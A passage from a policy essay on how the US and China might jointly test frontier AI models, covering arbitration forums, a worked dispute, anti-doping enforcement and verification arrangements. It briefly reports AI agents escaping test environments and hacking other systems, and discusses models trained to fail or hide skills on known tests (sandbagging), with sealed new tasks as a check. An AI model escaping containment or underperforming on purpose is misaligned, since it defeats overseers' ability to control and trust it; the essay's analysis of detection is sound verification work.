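States can also arbitrate with each other under a treaty, though neither the United States nor China has a good record of accepting unwelcome rulings. The United States rejected the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment for Nicaragua. China took no part in the Philippines' case over the South China Sea, which lasted more than three years, and rejected the 2016 award. India and Pakistan's 1960 treaty on the Indus rivers is a better model. Under it, technical differences go to a neutral expert and legal disputes go to arbitrators. In 2005 the World Bank appointed a Swiss engineer, Raymond Lafitte, to examine Pakistan's objections to an Indian dam at Baglihar. In 2007 he approved the dam with some design changes, and both governments accepted his decision. India suspended the treaty in 2025 after a terrorist attack, so a crisis can halt even a good procedure.

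National courts don't need the defendant's consent if they have jurisdiction, and they sometimes rule for a company from a rival country. In March 2021 an American judge blocked investment restrictions on the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi because the Pentagon had poorly justified calling it a Chinese military company. The Pentagon removed Xiaomi from its list of such companies two months later. A court could also review a ban based on an AI test. But a government institute in another country can usually claim immunity, and an American judge has no practical way to make the Chinese government restrict a model.

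| Forum | Who consents | Secret evidence | Likely speed | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical review panel | Developers and testers, through the testing scheme; both governments if it is international | Tasks and logs, read in a guarded room | Days to weeks | Loss of a licence or place in the scheme |
| Commercial arbitration | The developer and tester, by contract | Trade secrets, but classified material only with government permission | Days for an emergency order, months or more for an award | Courts, under the New York Convention |
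| State-to-state arbitration | Both governments, by treaty | Whatever governments agree to show | Usually years, unless the treaty sets deadlines | Mostly diplomatic pressure |
| National courts | Usually nobody, if the court has jurisdiction | Trade secrets under court orders, and sometimes classified material | Weeks for an urgent order, often years for a judgment | Strong at home, weak abroad |

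The best arrangement is probably a technical panel that both governments create by treaty. It would rule on identity, method and interpretation, and a legally trained chair would handle disclosure. Developers and testers could still agree to commercial arbitration in their contracts, and national courts could hear challenges to a government's ban. The panel should publish a list of its members with their past employers, funding and public statements. Allowing a short period for objections before each case might have brought Frattini's tweets to light in time.

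### One dispute from challenge to ruling

Suppose a developer in country X has a closed model, and the threshold is again a 20% success rate on cyberattack tasks. An institute in X and another in Y each test the model on 200 different tasks in a guarded computer room. The model completes 47 of X's tasks and 54 of Y's, or 101 out of 400. This is above the limit of 94 for a finding, so the temporary restriction begins. Both institutes are accredited for this kind of test, so the panel presumes they followed the agreed method.

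Ten days later the developer replies with four objections. It says that Y tested the wrong version, that Y's marking program was faulty, that one success shouldn't count, and that it can't defend itself properly without seeing Y's secret tasks.

The chair rules on disclosure first, because the other objections depend on it. The developer names an engineer, who reads the disputed tasks and logs in the guarded room but can't copy them or discuss their content with colleagues. Y would prefer to show nothing, but a finding that the developer can't test would be hard to defend in public. The panel then compares the hash of the tested weights with the one the developer signed before the test. The hashes match, so the panel rejects the first objection.

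The developer's engineer finds that in 16 of Y's tasks, the marking program recorded a success if the model merely printed the name of the target file. The model received credit for 11 of these. Y now has to show that the fault didn't cause the finding. The panel removes all 16 tasks, including the five that the model failed, because removing only the successes would unfairly lower the score. That leaves 90 successes out of 384. The limit for 384 tasks is 23.36%, which requires at least 90 successes, so the finding stands, but one fewer success would have overturned it.

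The last objection therefore decides the outcome. In one of Y's remaining tasks, the model got in with a password that Y's staff had left in a file by mistake. Y argues that real companies make the same mistake. The panel accepts this but removes the task, because the agreed task was to exploit a software flaw. The model now has 89 successes out of 383, one short of the 90 needed for a finding. The corrected success rates are very close, at 23.5% in X's test and 23.0% in Y's.

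On day 28 the panel sets the finding aside. It explains in its reasons that the result is inconclusive and doesn't show that the model is safe. It extends the restriction once, for 30 days, while the institutes run 800 new tasks with a corrected marking program. A finding now needs at least 179 successes. A model with a true success rate of 20% would reach that about 5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 26% would reach it about 99% of the time.

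The model completes 196. The developer calls the new test unfair but can't identify any departure from the method, so the presumption stands. On day 58 the panel upholds the finding and orders the developer to keep the weights private and offer the tested skill only to approved customers. If the developer later changes the model, the institutes retest it and check that the changes haven't caused new problems, as Kalkar and colleagues recommend after any correction.

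The developer has ten days to ask a separate group of three judges to annul the ruling. Like the Swiss court, they can consider whether a panel member was biased, whether both sides had a fair hearing and whether the panel exceeded its powers, but they don't recount the successes. The restriction stays in force meanwhile. If the judges dismiss the challenge, the treaty requires country X to enforce the ruling against its own company. If X refuses, Y can publish the ruling and keep the model out of its market, but it can't stop the developer from releasing the weights.

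## What would keep rival states in a testing system?

A government that loses a dispute can ignore the ruling or leave the testing system. Countries rarely leave the anti-doping system, because their athletes would lose access to the Olympics. AI testing offers no comparable benefit, so rival governments would need other reasons to stay.

### What holds countries in anti-doping

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) was founded in 1999. Governments and the Olympic movement each pay half its budget and generally divide the seats on its main decision-making bodies equally (Pells 2026, *The World Anti-Doping Agency wants to ban Trump and U.S. government officials*). Sports federations and national anti-doping agencies sign the World Anti-Doping Code, while governments join a UNESCO convention that, Pells reports, commits them to pay dues and follow WADA's rules.

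Penalties start with the national agency but can reach the whole country. WADA's *International Standard for Code Compliance by Signatories* (2025), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, classes each duty as general, high priority or critical. Critical duties include having an effective testing plan, paying laboratories on time and answering WADA's questionnaires. WADA gives an agency time to correct its faults and proposes penalties only if the agency doesn't correct them. If the agency objects, CAS decides, normally within three months of appointing its panel. Disputed penalties don't take effect until CAS orders them.

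For a breach of a critical duty, the usual penalties grow with time:

| Time since the first penalties | What the country can lose |
|---|---|
| None | The agency pays a fine, and an outside body supervises or takes over some or all of its work. The country can't host or win the right to host international events for a set period. Its officials can't attend the Olympics or other major events. |
| 12 months | Athletes can't represent the country. Organisers don't fly its flag or play its anthem at ceremonies. |
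| 24 months | The Olympic movement suspends its recognition of the agency. |

"Officials" includes heads of state, ministers, judges and army officers ranked captain or above. A host country's leader can still invite them, as Xi Jinping invited Vladimir Putin to the Beijing Olympics in 2022. Athletes may be able to compete as neutrals if they can show that the agency's failures didn't affect them.

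These penalties are powerful because there is only one Olympics and every other signatory has to enforce them. A president who doesn't care about drug testing may still want to host a world championship.

### Russia's standing in late 2026

The two-year penalty that CAS imposed over the Moscow data ended in December 2022. By then most international federations had excluded Russian teams because of the invasion of Ukraine. In October 2023 the IOC suspended Russia's Olympic committee for taking over sports bodies in occupied Ukrainian territory. The IOC has since lifted that suspension, and Ukraine has appealed.

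Russia's position now varies from sport to sport, as its ice hockey and curling cases show. The World Athletics council had Russia's future participation on its agenda in July. Recent disputes have mostly been about the war rather than doping, although in September 2023 WADA alleged that Russian sports law still conflicted with the Code, which RUSADA contested.

Russia hasn't abandoned international sport, despite more than a decade of scandal and punishment. It held its own BRICS Games in Kazan in 2024 but still goes to court to get its teams back into ordinary competitions, which suggests that it has no good substitute for the Olympics.

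### The unpaid dues

The United States is in better standing with WADA than Russia but has stopped paying its dues, which are the largest of any single country, according to Front Office Sports. It owes $11.4 million for 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to Mile A Minute's *WADA's 2027 budget rises to $56.3 million* (2026). The Biden administration withheld the first $3.6 million and the Trump administration withheld the rest. Russia hasn't paid either, but says it has tried. It blames sanctions and banking restrictions, and says a bank in Luxembourg may have frozen the $1.27 million it sent in December 2024 for the previous year.

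The American reasons for withholding dues from WADA go back to the case of the 23 Chinese swimmers. A spending law that Donald Trump signed in February 2026 withholds the money until outside auditors and anti-doping experts show that WADA's governing bodies "are operating consistent with their duties". Steptoe's *US tensions with WADA continue against an Olympic backdrop* describes this as a demand for proof that WADA is free of outside influence, particularly China's. WADA's president, Witold Bańka, replied that several audits already cover the agency and that contributions can't be conditional, according to AP's *At Olympics, anti-doping watchdog WADA rejects audit demand* (2026).

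Bańka also said in February that WADA was "financially very stable". Carveth (2026) reports in *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist* that by November WADA's own risk and audit committee considered finances the agency's biggest risk. The board still approved a budget of $56.3 million for 2027, up 8.5%. But WADA has already cut some of the research funding it meant to award in 2026, and it ran a deficit of $3.1 million in 2024.

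The Olympic movement matches what governments pay the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), so when a government withholds its dues, WADA could lose the matching money too. The American dues for 2026 are about $4 million, or 7% of WADA's 2027 budget. Losing the matching money as well would raise the loss to about 14%.

### Can WADA police the governments that fund it?

WADA can act against a country that provides a small share of its funding, as it did when it took Russia to CAS, but it has much less power over a government that stops paying. The compliance standard penalizes signatories that break their duties. The US government can withhold millions of dollars in dues without facing those penalties because the American signatory is USADA. USADA says that the dues are voluntary and that withholding them doesn't affect American athletes' right to compete.

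The United States regained a place on WADA's Executive Committee in 2023, according to testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, and lost it on 1 January 2025. *WADA tightens Olympic anti-doping rules despite US opposition* (相, 2026) reported that the Executive Committee unanimously approved rules in September 2026 to keep host agencies out of Olympic test planning. A working group had recommended this in June. The rules will apply to the 2028 Games in Los Angeles, and the American government had no vote on them.

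I doubt this penalty helps anyone, because it removed WADA's loudest critic from the meetings where members could have answered the criticism. WADA has also considered barring officials of non-paying countries from major events, which in theory could keep an American president out of an Olympics in Los Angeles. The American member led the rejection of that idea in 2024. WADA revived it in March 2026 and then put off the decision, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *WADA delays decision over potential ban of Trump from major sporting events*.

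Extra contributions can cause suspicion, as can withheld ones. WADA once welcomed almost $2.6 million in extra contributions from China, Egypt, India and Saudi Arabia for research and investigations. Nothing suggests that this money bought any favours, and the Cottier review found no bias towards China. But an American senator who already distrusts WADA will notice that China helped to pay for its investigations. Ordway (2025) makes a broader complaint in *The US has exposed the World Anti-Doping Agency's precarious funding model*, calling the split of funding between governments and the IOC "a fox guarding the henhouse".

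The American request for an audit is reasonable, but the condition attached to it is a problem. If every government could set terms for paying, the largest payers would run the agency. Weapons inspectors have a similar problem. *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) describes American limits on funding for two international agencies that the State Department itself credits with advancing US security.

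An AI testing office could avoid some of this, though the remedy here is an inference from WADA's troubles. If the office cost $30 million a year, the United States and China could each pay $75 million into accounts in a third country at the start, together enough for five years and very little money for either government. Outside auditors would report every year, even if nobody had complained. The treaty would also have to protect the accounts from sanctions, or a bank could freeze them, as one may have frozen Russia's dues. Advance payment wouldn't stop a government from leaving, but it would give the office time to finish its cases.

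### What could replace exclusion from the Olympics?

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that an AI safety pact doesn't need trust if cheating is "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly". A simple calculation shows why it needs both. Let G be what a state gains by cheating, p the chance that somebody catches it, and L what it loses if caught. Cheating pays when

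G > p × L

If a state would gain 10 by cheating and has a 50% chance of being caught, the loss from being caught has to be more than 20 to deter it. Raising the chance of detection to 90% reduces the necessary loss to about 11, but even certain detection wouldn't deter a state that stood to lose less than 10. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* argues that verification technology would let both countries slow down without naively trusting each other. Better technology increases the chance of detection but not the loss from being caught. In sport that loss comes from the Olympics, and AI testing would need another source for it.

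The European Union comes closest to having leverage over developers in both countries. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

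The Commission may soon use these powers. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research, which would put much pre-release testing outside the Commission's authority.

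Even if the Commission wins that argument, a developer can withhold its models from Europe. Meta did so with some Llama models in 2024, blaming unpredictable regulation. And a developer's loss of European customers wouldn't stop a government from using its model in the army.

Governments have other ways to put pressure on developers, but each works mainly in one direction:

| Lever | Who could use it | Against whom | Why it isn't enough |
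|---|---|---|---|
| The EU market | European Commission | American and Chinese developers | Developers can skip Europe, and military use continues |
| The US market and government contracts | US government | Chinese developers | It puts no pressure on Washington to open American models |
| The Chinese market and government contracts | Chinese government | American developers | OpenAI and Anthropic already keep their services out of mainland China |
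| Advanced chips | US government and its allies | Chinese developers | The US already restricts them, and China is building its own |
| Rare earths | Chinese government | American and allied manufacturers | Restrictions also hurt Chinese exporters and encourage new mines elsewhere |

Access to government contracts is the easiest benefit to withdraw. Several American agencies barred DeepSeek's app from official devices in 2025, and no treaty prevented them. But losing access to Pentagon contracts would not hurt a Chinese developer that never expected to win any.

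Access to chips looks like a stronger incentive. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising places to check on developers, because they can't build frontier models without it. In principle, the United States could sell China more chips if China agreed to testing. However, much American policy aims to keep China behind, and the United States can't use chips it never intends to sell as a reward. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes an allied AI project that would extend the chip restrictions and become the main site for monitoring frontier AI. China would have little reason to submit to monitoring by a project designed to keep it from competing.

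One comparison is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets the international rules against money laundering and whose risk group Wagman used to chair. Its members, including the United States and China, assess one another, and banks are more cautious with countries on its public lists. The task force has never listed the United States or China, although its 2016 assessment gave the United States the lowest grade for transparency about who owns companies. Public criticism may have helped persuade Congress to pass a law on company ownership in 2021, but the Treasury exempted American companies from it in 2025.

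The remaining incentive is reciprocity, where each side stays because it wants the other side's results. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes when reciprocity might sustain an agreement to declare large training runs. Both countries would have to expect AI development to continue, and neither could believe that a small temporary lead would bring a lasting monopoly. The burden of emergency efforts to catch up would also have to outweigh the benefits of secrecy. The article acknowledges that a large enough lead might be decisive. This is the central problem for any voluntary system, because a government that expects a six-month lead to be decisive won't give it up to see its rival's test results.

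### Open-weight models are a partial exception

Neither a state nor a developer can withdraw a model from testing if anyone can download it. CAISI didn't need China's permission to test GLM-5.2, and a Chinese institute doesn't need US permission to test OpenAI's gpt-oss. A developer that dislikes a result can refuse access to its next model only if it stops publishing weights.

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open models, so the United States learns far more from testing open models than China does. If American tests brought Chinese developers only bans and bad publicity, those developers would have more reason to close their weights.

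Open release also weakens the consequences of a finding. Italy's privacy regulator ordered a block on DeepSeek's app in January 2025, but Italians could still download the weights and run them. The EU's AI Act exempts open models from some rules, but not from those for models with systemic risk. The Commission could still fine a developer, but it couldn't retrieve copies that people had already downloaded. Testing is therefore most useful before publication, when outsiders still need the developer's cooperation.

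### Four arrangements

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), a paper by twelve researchers including American and Chinese scholars, recommends that governments turn broad goals into concrete claims that somebody can check. One such claim would be "This model completes fewer than 20% of these cyberattack tasks, with this much computing", whereas "Our model is safe" is too broad to check. The paper discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and describes the mechanisms as varying in maturity. The comparison of arrangements that follows is an inference based on concrete claims like the one above.

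Under reciprocal testing, an American institute would test Chinese models and a Chinese institute would test American ones, one for one. Each government would get results from people it already trusts, and if one side blocked a test, the other could block the next. The New START treaty let the United States and Russia each make up to 18 nuclear inspections a year on this principle. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of Covid. Reciprocity had kept both states in the system for years, but it didn't stop Russia from suspending its participation in 2023, after relations broke down over Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026. Reciprocal testing is also a lot to ask of AI developers, who would have to let a rival state's experts probe their closed models.

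Both sides could send encrypted models and tests to a laboratory in a third country, such as Singapore or Switzerland. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes something similar, a data centre that both sides have verified and that runs computations without exposing private data. Other governments would probably trust the laboratory's results more than those of either rival. But the model weights would have to leave their own countries, and a single break-in could expose the best models of both. The host would also come under great pressure from whichever rival it depends on for trade or defence.

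**Shared tests at home.** The two institutes agree on a set of tasks, and each runs them on its own country's models with a few observers from the other side present. The weights stay where they are, but each side reveals its tasks, its scores and something about how it runs a test. This arrangement partly resembles "AI safety in parallel", which Sheehan (2026) presents as modest and pragmatic in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*.

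The developer may see the tasks in advance and teach the model to fail them. Observers could guard against this by bringing some new tasks in a sealed file. Suppose the model completes 10 of the 200 shared tasks (5%) but 13 of 50 new ones of similar difficulty (26%). That gap is more than three standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The observers would have to write new tasks for each test, and a model that had learned to hide the whole skill would fail both sets.

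**A standing international body.** A permanent agency would write the rules, accredit testers and keep the register of tests. Smaller countries would get results they can't produce themselves, and the system wouldn't depend on how any one summit went. It is also the hardest arrangement to agree on. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) finds that American and Chinese policy statements differ on the role of bodies such as the United Nations. All 193 UN members met in Geneva in July 2026 for a dialogue on AI, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, but joining a dialogue is a much smaller commitment than admitting inspectors.

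The International Atomic Energy Agency, which people who want an AI agency often have in mind, is a worse precedent than it sounds. Its compulsory inspections are mainly for countries without nuclear weapons, while the United States and China choose which civilian sites to offer for inspection. An AI agency with the same exemption could not require testing in the two countries that matter most here.

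| Arrangement | What each side must reveal | What each side gains |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal testing | Access to closed models, and some of its testing methods | First-hand results from its own experts |
| Third-country laboratory | Encrypted weights and tests, held abroad | Results that outsiders are more likely to believe |
| Shared tests at home | Tasks, scores and a view of the procedure | Comparable scores, with some evidence that they are genuine |
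| Standing international body | Whatever the treaty requires, permanently | Stable rules, and results that every member can use |

### Objections

Both developers and governments worry about leaked secrets. Even from a score, a rival can learn how far ahead or behind it is. Dong proposes cryptographic proofs to address this worry in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by a Tsinghua University centre. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that sharing general technical measurements is unlikely to change the balance between the two countries, because the leading companies in both probably know them already. That argument is convincing for average scores but much less so for attack logs, which should stay in the guarded room.

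Some observers will be spies, or will at least have to report to spies when they get home. The host can reject individual observers, and one who only hands over a sealed file and takes away a signed score will learn little. These safeguards won't end the suspicion, though. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says the new US-China talks are vulnerable to worries about intent, access and security, among other worries.

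American export law is a more practical obstacle. It can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States, so a Chinese observer in California might need a licence to see some of the code. An American rule would also have controlled exports of the most advanced closed model weights, but the Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025, before companies had to comply. A similar rule could prevent testing in a laboratory abroad. Testing American models in the United States mostly avoids the problem because the model and chips don't move. The government could write a narrow exemption for foreign observers.

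A joint test could make a bad method respectable, and I find this objection the hardest to answer. If both governments approve a weak test, a developer that passes it can advertise the result, and anyone who still thinks the model is dangerous has to dispute the judgment of both governments. Scher and Thiergart warn that evaluation science is so young that many important properties may stay impossible to verify, even with perfect security and the right model. As with accreditation, the two sides could limit the damage by starting with cyber tests and letting each result expire after a few months. They should also publish what they didn't test. I still expect some politicians to ignore these limits and call the model safe.

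### Which arrangement asks least?

Shared tests at home require the least from both sides. No weights cross a border, no third country has to guard them, and neither government has to accept a permanent inspector. The results are weaker than those of reciprocal testing because the host controls the building and the computers. That is probably the right tradeoff for a first agreement between countries that are still arguing over whether to have an incident alert system.

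They could start even smaller by leaving out closed models and observers. The American and Chinese institutes would each write 200 cyberattack tasks, publish a hash of them, run all 400 on GLM-5.3 and gpt-oss, and exchange scores on the same day. Both models are already public, so neither side would have to reveal one, and each would learn whether the other's testers are competent. IFP recommends using the bilateral dialogue to prepare verification measures, and this exercise would be an inexpensive item for its agenda.

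If the scores agreed, the institutes could move on to one closed model from each country, each tested in its own country with observers. If the scores disagreed, both sides could use the same files and tasks to look for the reason. A government that left after the first round would have disclosed 200 tasks and used a few weeks of staff time.
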